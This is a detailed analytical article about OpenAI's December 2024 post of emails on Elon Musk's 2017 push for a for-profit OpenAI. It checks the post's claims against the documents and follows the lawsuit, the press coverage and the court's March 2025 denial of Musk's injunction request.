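# OpenAI's December 2024 post "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit"

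## The lawsuit and what OpenAI published

OpenAI (2024) published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* on its website on 13 December 2024, while Musk was suing to keep OpenAI from turning itself into a more ordinary for-profit business. The post consists of a timeline and a set of emails, text messages and company records. OpenAI's central claim is that in 2017 Musk "not only wanted, but actually created" a for-profit company to become the new OpenAI, and that he walked away when the other founders would not give him more than half of the shares and full control.

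On the day OpenAI published the post, its lawyers asked a federal judge in Oakland, California, to deny Musk's request for a court order against the restructuring. So the post is one party's evidence, published during a lawsuit. That doesn't make the documents in it less real, but OpenAI chose them and wrote the text connecting them.

### The people and the company

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launch OpenAI in December 2015. He pledged $1 billion, according to OpenAI's counterclaims against him (OpenAI, 2025). He gave about $45 million, according to his own lawyer at a hearing (Fortune, 2025). Altman was running Y Combinator, a startup incubator, at the time and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman was chief technology officer and Sutskever was chief scientist. From July to September 2017 the four negotiated over a for-profit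 OpenAI, and most of the post is about those talks. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and formed xAI, a direct competitor, in March 2023.

In 2017 Shivon Zilis was, in OpenAI's words, "operating as a liaison between Elon and OpenAI". She later sat on OpenAI's board and became an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, according to Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit*. The post contains three of her text-message conversations, two with Brockman from 2017 and one with Altman from October 2022. She had joined Musk's suit against OpenAI as a plaintiff a month before OpenAI published them. She had left the case by May 2025, when Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed only Musk and xAI as plaintiffs.

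OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation described it as "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A nonprofit can take donations but has no shares to sell. OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company governed by the nonprofit, in which outsiders could invest for a limited return. Microsoft has since invested roughly $13 billion, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025).

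By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to change its structure again. Reuters' *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024) described a plan to make the core business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control the business but would own a minority stake. OpenAI had just closed a $6.6 billion funding round that could value it at $157 billion, and it faced a two-year deadline to restructure, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). OpenAI (2026) later told the court that a "substantially different" version of the plan Musk attacked closed on 28 October 2025, with provisions confirming that the nonprofit remained in control.

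### Two lawsuits and a motion

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AI for humanity's benefit rather than for profit. He withdrew that suit in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing*, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. OpenAI moved to dismiss it in October. Its lawyers wrote that "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" now came "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

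Musk amended the federal complaint on 14 November. It grew from 15 claims to 26 (Insurance Journal, 2024). He now accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to eliminate their competitors in generative AI. xAI and Zilis joined him as plaintiffs. The new defendants included Microsoft; the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft; and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had held a non-voting seat at OpenAI.

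Then, on 29 November, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting while the case is still undecided. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, together with xAI, wanted the judge to bar the defendants from:

- making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
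- sharing board members between OpenAI and Microsoft, or profiting from confidential information that had passed between the companies that way;
- converting the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets, including its intellectual property;
- having OpenAI do business with any entity in which a defendant held a material financial interest.

Their main argument for urgency was that unwinding OpenAI after a conversion would be "grievously costly, complex, and burdensome", so they asked the court to keep things as they were until it had heard the case. They also alleged that at least one major investor in OpenAI's October funding round had since declined to invest in xAI.

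Courts rarely grant such orders because they give the plaintiff some of what it seeks before trial, on limited evidence. A plaintiff must ordinarily show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also allows a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" on the merits can still get the order if the hardships tip sharply its way and it meets the other two conditions.

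Musk's request to stop the conversion was based on the law of charitable trusts, which requires donated assets to be used for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave them. His lawyers relied on a California case in which a donor had given $1 million for a chair at UCLA's medical school, on stated conditions. An appeals court held that the donor could sue over the university's failure to meet those conditions. The lawyers argued that Musk was in the same position because he had donated on condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, own the technology it developed, and work openly on safe AI.

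Musk, however, had no document like the UCLA donor's. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later noted that there was no contract or gift instrument setting out terms, only emails. What Musk had intended, and what Altman and Brockman had promised him, had to be worked out from old correspondence. This partly explains why OpenAI thought it worth publishing a web page full of emails on the day its brief was due.

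In the motion, Musk's lawyers wrote that Altman and Brockman proposed converting OpenAI to a for-profit in 2017, and that Musk emailed them on 20 September telling them to continue as a nonprofit or lose his funding. According to the lawyers, they committed to the nonprofit, and Musk then donated at least another $10,275,000. The lawyers argued that Musk had made his intention clear and a trust existed by the time of that email at the latest. OpenAI included the same email in its post, but presented it as the end of a negotiation in which Musk had also wanted a for-profit.

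### OpenAI's brief, and the part of it that the post supports

OpenAI called the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor" in its opposition brief, as Berg (2024) reported in *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit*. Much of the brief was about antitrust law. According to Law360, OpenAI argued that Musk had not named a single investor who had turned xAI down because of a boycott, and had no evidence that xAI was short of money. It also said it preferred investors who stay out of rival companies because an investor with access to one company's confidential information could misuse it at another. It argued that the court had no live dispute to settle over shared board members because Hoffman and Templeton had both left. Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft each denied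 any unlawful agreement between them and described the market for AI funding as robust.

OpenAI also complained that Musk had waited months after suing to ask for an injunction. It said the injunction would cripple its business and mission to the advantage of Musk's own AI company, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. On the charitable trust, it denied there was any evidence that Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had "solicited his donations subject to these commitments".

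The post supports that last argument, and the charge that Musk was suing as a competitor. If Musk was ready in the summer of 2017 to move OpenAI into a for-profit company, it is harder to believe that he had given his money on the firm condition that it never become one. His claim depends on that condition because, as the pseudonymous lay guide *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* points out, without a trust there is no breach. But the argument concerns what Musk wanted, and leaves open what Altman and Brockman promised. It is also weaker for the money Musk gave after the talks collapsed, since by then he had told them in writing to remain a nonprofit.

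Nothing in the post touches the antitrust claims. OpenAI does not mention the terms it set for investors or the overlapping board seats there, and Microsoft comes up only in connection with a 2018 computing deal. Nor does OpenAI describe the restructuring that Musk was trying to stop, or refer to a charitable trust. Someone who had read only the post would take the dispute to be about whether Musk had been consistent, which is a smaller question than any of the four requests before the judge. (She denied all four in March 2025.)

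### The form of the post

The post opens with a timeline of twelve entries, from November 2015, when Musk questioned the nonprofit structure, to March 2023, when he started xAI. OpenAI then briefly states its case, ending by telling Musk "You can't sue your way to AGI" and saying he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". It then goes through the twelve entries again in detail, with any evidence it has for each.

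That evidence consists of eleven email threads, three iMessage conversations, and official records for xAI and Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation that Musk's wealth manager registered on 15 September 2017. Between these documents, OpenAI narrates events as "we". Some of this narration, such as the account of Musk's farewell meeting with the staff in February 2018, has no supporting document.

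OpenAI replaced email addresses and many names in the documents with the word "redacted". It also blacked out whole passages, some several lines long, without giving a reason. Axios warned that the emails came "without full context".

OpenAI had first made this argument nine months earlier. On 5 March 2024, days after the first suit, OpenAI (2024) published a shorter post, "OpenAI and Elon Musk", with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever among its named authors. They wrote that Musk had wanted majority equity, "initial board control" and the job of CEO. OpenAI made much the same claim in its answer to the first suit, and Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's prediction that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, would prove the claim.

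The March post included four emails, about the size of the 2015 funding pledge, a merger with Tesla, the need for billions of dollars a year, and how open OpenAI's science should be, but no documents from the 2017 negotiations. The December post supplied those documents: the Zilis messages, Musk's email about board seats, the letter in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to his terms, and the registration record. Not all of this was new, since Musk's November complaint had included his angry reply to that letter as an attachment.

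OpenAI's December post also leaves out the donation totals from its March post (less than $45 million from Musk, more than $90 million from others), although they matter to a claim about donated assets. In the sentence listing Musk's terms, OpenAI changed "initial board control" to "absolute control", though it had already used "full control" elsewhere in the March post.

OpenAI introduces its December evidence by calling Musk's latest filing "his fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". The count is correct, as Musk made four filings in nine months: the state suit in February, the federal suit in August, the amended complaint on 14 November and the injunction motion on 29 November. OpenAI had already called the amended complaint "Elon's third attempt" in a statement that Insurance Journal carried. "Reframe" is less accurate, because only the August and mid-November filings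 recast his case. The state suit was the original framing, and the injunction motion brought no new claims but asked for early relief on some of the 26 that Musk had filed two weeks before.

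## What the published documents show, claim by claim

Nearly all the quotations in the post match the emails that OpenAI printed beneath them. But some headings go beyond what the documents under them show, and some quotations are cut short.

### The 2015 structure and the cost of computing

OpenAI's first claim is that Musk questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, and he did. On 20 November Altman emailed him a plan for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders to follow. Musk answered that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator, that the structure didn't "seem optimal", and that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. (A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation.)

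In its narration, OpenAI replaced Musk's reason for suggesting a for-profit company with an ellipsis. He was objecting to Altman's plan to pay researchers a salary from the nonprofit and give them Y Combinator stock, a mixture he thought "muddies the alignment of incentives". He doesn't seem to have pressed the idea of a for-profit. On 8 December he sent Altman a draft opening for the launch announcement that described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". That draft was already in the court file in 2024, but OpenAI left it out of the post.

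OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. The documents are from June and July, and they show a change of mind. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that massive computing clusters "play a less important role" than ideas from top people. By 12 June 2017, after work on a program that played the video game Dota 2, he thought progress depended on running bigger and faster individual experiments, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

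On 12 July Sutskever sent a follow-up email titled "The business of building AGI". He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, and estimated that this would cost no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for AGI. The documents support OpenAI's claim, though the billions were a forecast and the immediate cost was under $20 million. Sutskever also left open where the money would come from.

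### Who wanted a for-profit in the summer of 2017

OpenAI's first evidence for its claim that "We and Elon agreed that a for-profit was the next step" is a text that Brockman sent to Zilis, Musk's liaison, on 13 July, the night of a meeting with Musk. By Brockman's account, Musk said that the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's summary, not Musk's own wording, but he had little reason to slant it at the time, especially to Musk's liaison. He also mentioned that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask someone to donate, so Musk had not given up on donations.

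On 21 July Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's AI plans and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and set out three stages: a research nonprofit through the end of 2017, a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date. Musk said he had "a tentative game plan". On 11 August, after OpenAI's program beat top human players at one-on-one Dota, he wrote that it was time "to make the next step for OpenAI".

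Brockman uses the word "for-profit" and gives a start date, though Musk never uses the word in these messages. But by September Musk was writing about preferred shares and common stockholders, which a nonprofit cannot have, so he clearly wanted a for-profit too. The claim of agreement therefore holds up, but it makes the post's title look one-sided, since Brockman and Sutskever wanted the same change. The agreement is also awkward for Musk's lawyers, whose motion presented him as the nonprofit's defender.

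### Majority equity, the job of CEO and the $80 billion

According to OpenAI's next heading, Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". The evidence differs for each.

On equity, OpenAI relies on a 4 September text in which the sender, whom it identifies as Zilis, wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". This is the impression of someone involved in the negotiation. In the published documents, Musk himself comes close to saying this only once, on 13 September, when he described the first investment round as "supermajority me", but a supermajority of one round need not be a majority of the company. He probably wanted more than half, but OpenAI published nothing in which he names a figure.

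OpenAI's post covers the job of CEO in one sentence of narration. A letter further down, which Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk on 20 September, is better evidence. They reminded him that he had said he needed the title to show everyone that he was "the one who is in charge", and that he had also said he hated being CEO. Musk did not dispute this in either of his replies.

OpenAI also says that on one call Musk told the others he didn't care about equity personally and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. The post includes no notes from that call and gives no date for it. OpenAI repeated the allegation in its April 2025 counterclaims, but that isn't independent confirmation.

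### The arithmetic of Musk's board plan

The evidence on control is much more detailed. The proposal discussed in the 4 September texts would always give Musk three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was larger. Nine days later he emailed Sutskever and Brockman to ask for "four (not three)". Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold the other three seats, elected by the common shareholders, so the board would start with seven members. Musk wanted it to grow to twelve and probably sixteen, as lead investors, allies and independent members joined. At sixteen, his four seats would give him 25 percent, which he called his "min comfort level".

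He added a rule for that growth: a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed.

| Directors on the board | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Under this rule any two directors could block a new one, and so prevent the dilution of Musk's share of the board. Adding an eighth director to the board of seven would take six votes. The other founders had only three, so at least three of Musk's four appointees would have to agree. The same is true at every later size, because *n* − 1 of the *n* directors must agree and only *n* − 4 of them are not Musk's appointees. If his appointees voted as he wished, his majority could not end without his consent.

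The rule also limited Musk, because any two of the other three founders could stop him from adding an ally. All this is an inference from the voting rule, and nobody states it in the published emails. Musk, who wrote that he was "super tired", may not have worked this out. He thought that board fights in which one vote mattered basically never happened.

Musk wrote that under the plan he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", so he can say that his control would have been temporary. But he set no date for the change, and it could not happen without his consent, so Sutskever and Brockman had grounds for worrying about "absolute control", as they put it a week later. In its narration, OpenAI quotes Musk's sentence only as far as "control of the company" and omits the part about quick change. OpenAI was more careful in its counterclaims, where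 it alleged that he demanded sole control "at least in the short term".

OpenAI left out an email that would have helped its case here. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. As she understood them, they could accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he put in five to ten hours a week. Their non-negotiable condition was "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would spread after two or three years. Musk answered, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." His board plan, sixteen days later, contained no such guarantee.

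### The company registered on 15 September

OpenAI puts the most emphasis on its claim that Musk "actually created" a for-profit. It cites a registration record and a franchise tax report for Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. These official records are good evidence that the company existed and that someone registered it on 15 September 2017, two days after the board email.

OpenAI adds that Musk directed Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, to set the company up, and that it was "the proposed future structure of OpenAI". The name, the date and Birchall's job make this account easy to believe, but OpenAI printed no message containing Musk's order, and none of the printed emails names the company. Registering a company is also a small step, and nothing in the post suggests that this one ever had staff, money or assets.

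### The exchange of 20 September

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by him and Brockman. The day before, Sutskever and Brockman had been close to making their "final commitment", but then realised they had not seriously considered what would happen if the company succeeded.

They argued that the founders' freedom to quit, which Musk had called their greatest power, would be worth little once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter far more than any individual in it. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation he had shown them how much control mattered to him, and he might choose to keep it whatever he intended now. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis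 Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, could create one. They therefore thought it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could design a different one.

That argument would apply to anyone with the same powers, and Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They told him that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him when his stated reasons had changed, whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to avoid the question. OpenAI mentions none of this in its narration. By writing "As we told Elon", it also obscures the fact that Altman received the letter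 and did not sign it.

They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pushing on control because they thought their equity was good enough. "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation," they wrote. People don't usually admit such things to make themselves look good, so the letter is fairly strong evidence of what the two of them thought at the time.

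OpenAI's heading for this exchange, "We rejected Elon's terms", is only partly right. Sutskever and Brockman objected to the control structure, but they also offered to give up equity and to make themselves "easily firable", and they asked all four to meet that day. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later, writing, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". OpenAI's narration quotes only two parts of these replies, "Discussions are over" and a follow-up in which Musk said he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms. The narration omits the sentence about continuing as a nonprofit, on which Musk's lawyers had based much of their motion, but the post prints the full email. The post also prints Altman's reply, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!",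 without comment.

OpenAI's post gives the time of all three replies as 2:17 PM. In the court exhibit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk's second message is from 3:08 PM and Altman's is from 9:17 the next morning, so Altman had a night to think before he endorsed the nonprofit. The two copies of the letter also differ slightly, though the argument is the same. Where Sutskever and Brockman describe considering their commitment, OpenAI's version reads "even the non-solicit agreement" and the exhibit reads "given the non-solicit agreement."

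### The missing messages about staying a nonprofit

OpenAI's timeline goes straight from this exchange to January 2018, omitting the messages most relevant to Musk's claim that the others promised him a nonprofit. Those messages were already in the court file when the post came out.

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Musk replied "Ok". That evening she reported that Altman was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it", and that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the for-profit was not happening. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, plus perhaps $100 million from a possible donor who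 had disliked the for-profit plan.

These reports are second-hand and fall short of a signed promise, but they show that Musk heard, within two days of his ultimatum about funding, that all three wanted to continue as a nonprofit. The judge cited the message about continuing with the nonprofit when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI later said in *The truth Elon left out* that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a public benefit corporation but were open to the nonprofit if it could raise enough money.

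### Tesla and Musk's departure

The heading for January 2018 is the least accurate in the post. According to OpenAI, Musk said that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". He did not mention a merger in the email printed below the heading, dated 31 January. He did predict "certain failure relative to Google", but the only paths he could think of were "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once. He wrote that expanding OpenAI would take a major increase in donations and a stronger board.

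The December post left out stronger evidence for this heading. On 1 February Musk forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then leading AI work at Tesla, who thought OpenAI's most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk called this "exactly right" and Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI had quoted both remarks in its March 2024 post. The heading is therefore close to what Musk thought on 1 February, but it misdescribes the January email. OpenAI later misdescribed Karpathy's email in its counterclaims, where it called the Tesla plan a "for-profit pivot". Karpathy had used those words for a different option he thought less promising, in which OpenAI would build its own product.

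The post also includes Brockman's reply to Musk that night. OpenAI's own text quotes his hope for "a major expansion of OpenAI" but not his advice to "[t]ry our best to remain a non-profit", which appears under the heading "Moral high ground". Brockman also reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", which helps explain what OpenAI did next.

Musk resigned in February. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting on 20 February he told the staff to pursue their own path to raising billions a year. Its counterclaims give a similar account, but neither they nor the post provide a document to support it. The post also leaves out two 2018 emails that would have supported OpenAI's wider case. In March Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times, and in April she told him it would involve "a rather unique subsidiary structure".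 Musk had therefore been told of something like the capped-profit company about a year before OpenAI announced it.

### "Billions per year" and the offers of equity

The December 2018 quotation is accurate. On December 26, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI's heading presents this as an instruction to raise the money, though it is closer to a prediction of failure. Musk didn't say where the billions should come from or mention a for-profit, but he is unlikely to have thought donations alone could supply them.

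Nine days earlier, Altman had sent Musk a long update that mentioned moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He also offered to discuss fundraising, which he preferred not to put in email. Musk replied "Sounds good" and suggested an evening to meet. OpenAI's post places that reply right after the Microsoft deal and the offer to talk, so it can look like approval of the deal, though Musk may only have been agreeing to meet.

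OpenAI says it sent Musk an advance copy of the announcement of the capped-profit company and that his "only feedback" was a request to make clear he had no financial interest. The post includes no email to support this, but the court file does. Altman sent the draft on 6 March 2019, and Musk made the request on 11 March while sharing a Bloomberg story about the launch. The published correspondence contains no objection from him.

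OpenAI also claims that it offered Musk equity "[m]ultiple times over the years" and that he declined. It cites texts from October 2022 in which Altman asks Zilis whether *she* had once offered Musk stock. She replies that someone had and that he declined, but she thinks Altman may have asked him directly. Altman then drafts a message to Musk that recalls the earlier offer and renews it. The texts support one earlier refusal, recalled from memory, and one new offer. In his published reply, Musk says only that they should talk that week. OpenAI's narration doesn't mention what prompted the exchange. Musk had seen a report valuing OpenAI at $20 billion and had called it "a bait and switch". Altman's draft reply began, "I agree this feels bad".

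### The March 2023 pause letter

The post ends with a registration record for xAI, dated 9 March 2023, and a claim about an open letter that Musk signed thirteen days later. The letter asked AI labs to pause training anything stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI argues that no other company had reached GPT-4's level, so "this was a call for only OpenAI to stop development."

The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), does not support that. It is addressed to "all AI labs" and calls for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that would "include all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The pause would have applied to any company trying to overtake GPT-4, including xAI, whether or not it already had a GPT-4-level system.

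OpenAI was the leader, so a pause might well have set it back the most, and Musk had just founded a competitor. Altman also said at MIT in April 2023 that an earlier version of the letter had included the claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which suggests that the drafters had OpenAI in mind. But he added, "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If so, the request was for OpenAI to hold off on a training run that it had not started.

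## How the press, commentators and the court received it

### The news coverage

Most news outlets accepted the post's main claim, that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, though they usually attributed it to OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI had published a "trove" of messages to argue that Musk "initially backed for-profit status". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024) said the messages indicated that he "originally supported" a more traditional corporate structure. "Initially" and "originally" are a little misleading, since Musk did not press the idea until 2017.

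CNBC went through the documents in more detail, in a story NBC Bay Area ran as *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017*. The headline states OpenAI's claim as fact, and a member of OpenAI's legal team told CNBC that Musk had questioned the nonprofit model from the first day. But CNBC also quoted two passages that OpenAI's narration leaves out: Musk's remark that his initial control "will change quickly", and Brockman's advice to try to remain a nonprofit. The story repeated OpenAI's claim that in January 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, but the email it then quoted contains no such proposal.

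Axios warned that the emails lacked context. For example, it noted that the early emails were also about whether OpenAI should belong to Y Combinator, and that Musk first suggested a for-profit company in reply to that plan. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* focused more on why OpenAI had published them. "It's pretty clear what OpenAI is trying to do here," it commented, noting that OpenAI had answered Musk's first lawsuit in the same way.

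An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the dispute centered on "a 2017 internal power struggle", which describes the emails fairly. But most readers heard about only one side of that struggle. Axios quoted Sutskever and Brockman's fear that Musk would keep "absolute control", but Axios, Reuters, CNBC and Engadget all left out that the same letter questioned Altman's motives.

### What Musk's side said

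Musk and xAI did not immediately respond to CNBC, and a lawyer for Musk did not immediately respond to Reuters. None of these stories carried a direct reply to the post, so his side's answer has to come from what his lawyers argued in court and told reporters.

The best argument on Musk's side concerned the end of the 2017 negotiations. Musk told the others to continue as a nonprofit or lose his money, and Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. If so, what Musk had wanted in August hardly matters, because the question is what Altman and Brockman knew about the money they went on accepting. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, made this argument in a statement quoted in Fortune (2025), saying he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman took the donations "knowing full well" that they were for the public's benefit. The argument is stronger for the donations Musk made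 after September 2017 than for the earlier ones.

Toberoff had more trouble explaining why there was no contract. At a hearing on 4 February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without one. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust". That is believable for 2015, but by September 2017 the trust had weakened and Musk still didn't get a signed document.

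Six days after the hearing, Musk offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, through a lawyer and on behalf of a group of buyers. The offer gave OpenAI a newer version of the argument in its post. OpenAI asked the judge to add the offer to the record, arguing that Musk could not claim that the assets must never be transferred while trying to buy them himself. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Musk later said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up the conversion.

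In June 2025, Musk's lawyers came closer to commenting on OpenAI's publicity when they asked the court to dismiss its counterclaims. MLex's *Musk files reply for dismissal of OpenAI's US counterclaims over for-profit status* (2025) quotes them as saying the counterclaims, "like so much of its conduct surrounding this litigation", were a "crisis-comms campaign" to distract from OpenAI's founding as a charity.

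### Do Musk's motives matter?

People who follow AI safety could soon read the post's emails in sequence with those already in the court file, and not all of them sided with OpenAI. Some found the doubts about Altman more worrying than Musk's demands, and one thought personal ambition had partly driven both men.

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the emails OpenAI published made Musk "far less sympathetic" on the question of his donations, but this was a parenthesis in an article otherwise about OpenAI's troubles. In March 2025, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten published *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, which he credited to an unnamed outsider who had studied the case. It reported that Musk said he had objected to the profit focus, while Altman said Musk had agreed but wanted to be in charge. That is probably too neutral, because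 the emails show Musk negotiating over shares and board seats in a for-profit company. Altman's version is therefore better supported for the summer of 2017, and Musk's only for the period after the talks failed.

Critics of the restructuring had a more basic objection: even if Musk was a hypocrite, his motives didn't determine whether a charity could lawfully give up control of its business.

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, made this kind of case with no stake in Musk's past. On 27 December 2024 it applied to file a brief as an amicus curiae, an outsider who offers the court an argument. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only Musk's request to stop the restructuring and does not address boycotts or board seats. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI's did not. Encode told the court that no party had written or paid for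 the brief.

Encode's argument was mostly about directors' duties. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and they owe the public no duty. Encode also pointed to OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It asked how a company that owed its investors a return could legally do that. It also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

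Encode then used the post against OpenAI. OpenAI had published the October 2022 texts to show that it offered Musk equity, but in them Altman also wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". He added that the founders had seen no other way to raise the capital and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". Encode pointed out that the nonprofit board would lose the power to cancel equity under the new plan. The texts are good evidence that in 2022 Altman regarded the nonprofit's power over investors as a safeguard, although a private message meant to calm an angry donor isn't a binding promise.

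Others were raising similar objections, none of which depended on what Musk had wanted in 2017. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that a nonprofit can ordinarily change its purpose only once the original purpose is defunct. He cited the March of Dimes, which moved on to other work after polio, the disease it was founded to fight, was effectively eradicated. OpenAI's purpose of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit, he said, was "very much still ongoing". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court that she was reviewing the plan and could seek an injunction in state court, according to Astral Codex Ten. In late January, a coalition of 25 charities asked California's attorney general to act as well.

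OpenAI (2025) replied on 14 March that the "non-profit isn't going anywhere" and denied that any "conversion" of it was planned. It said the nonprofit would hold a significant stake in the new public benefit corporation, making it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, and that OpenAI had already had for-profit subsidiaries for years. It also said that Musk had "in a way" been right in 2017 that the structure needed to evolve.

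This answers people who thought the nonprofit would disappear. But Encode's complaint was about control, which OpenAI did not mention, and a rich nonprofit with a minority stake would not have control. OpenAI seems to have partly conceded the point later, since the restructuring it completed in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control.

### The order of 4 March 2025

At the February hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", Fortune reported. But she also said "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

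A month later the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four of Musk's requests. The antitrust and self-dealing requests failed because the plaintiffs lacked evidence or had no right to sue. Only the ruling on the third request, to stop the conversion, depended on the founders' emails.

The judge listed seven email exchanges that Musk had submitted and some of his later posts on X. Several of the exchanges have little to do with OpenAI's legal form, such as a note congratulating the founders "on a great beginning". The most useful to Musk were the September 2017 exchange that ended the talks and a June 2015 exchange in which Altman described a nonprofit that would use its technology "for the good of the world" and Musk replied "Agree on all."

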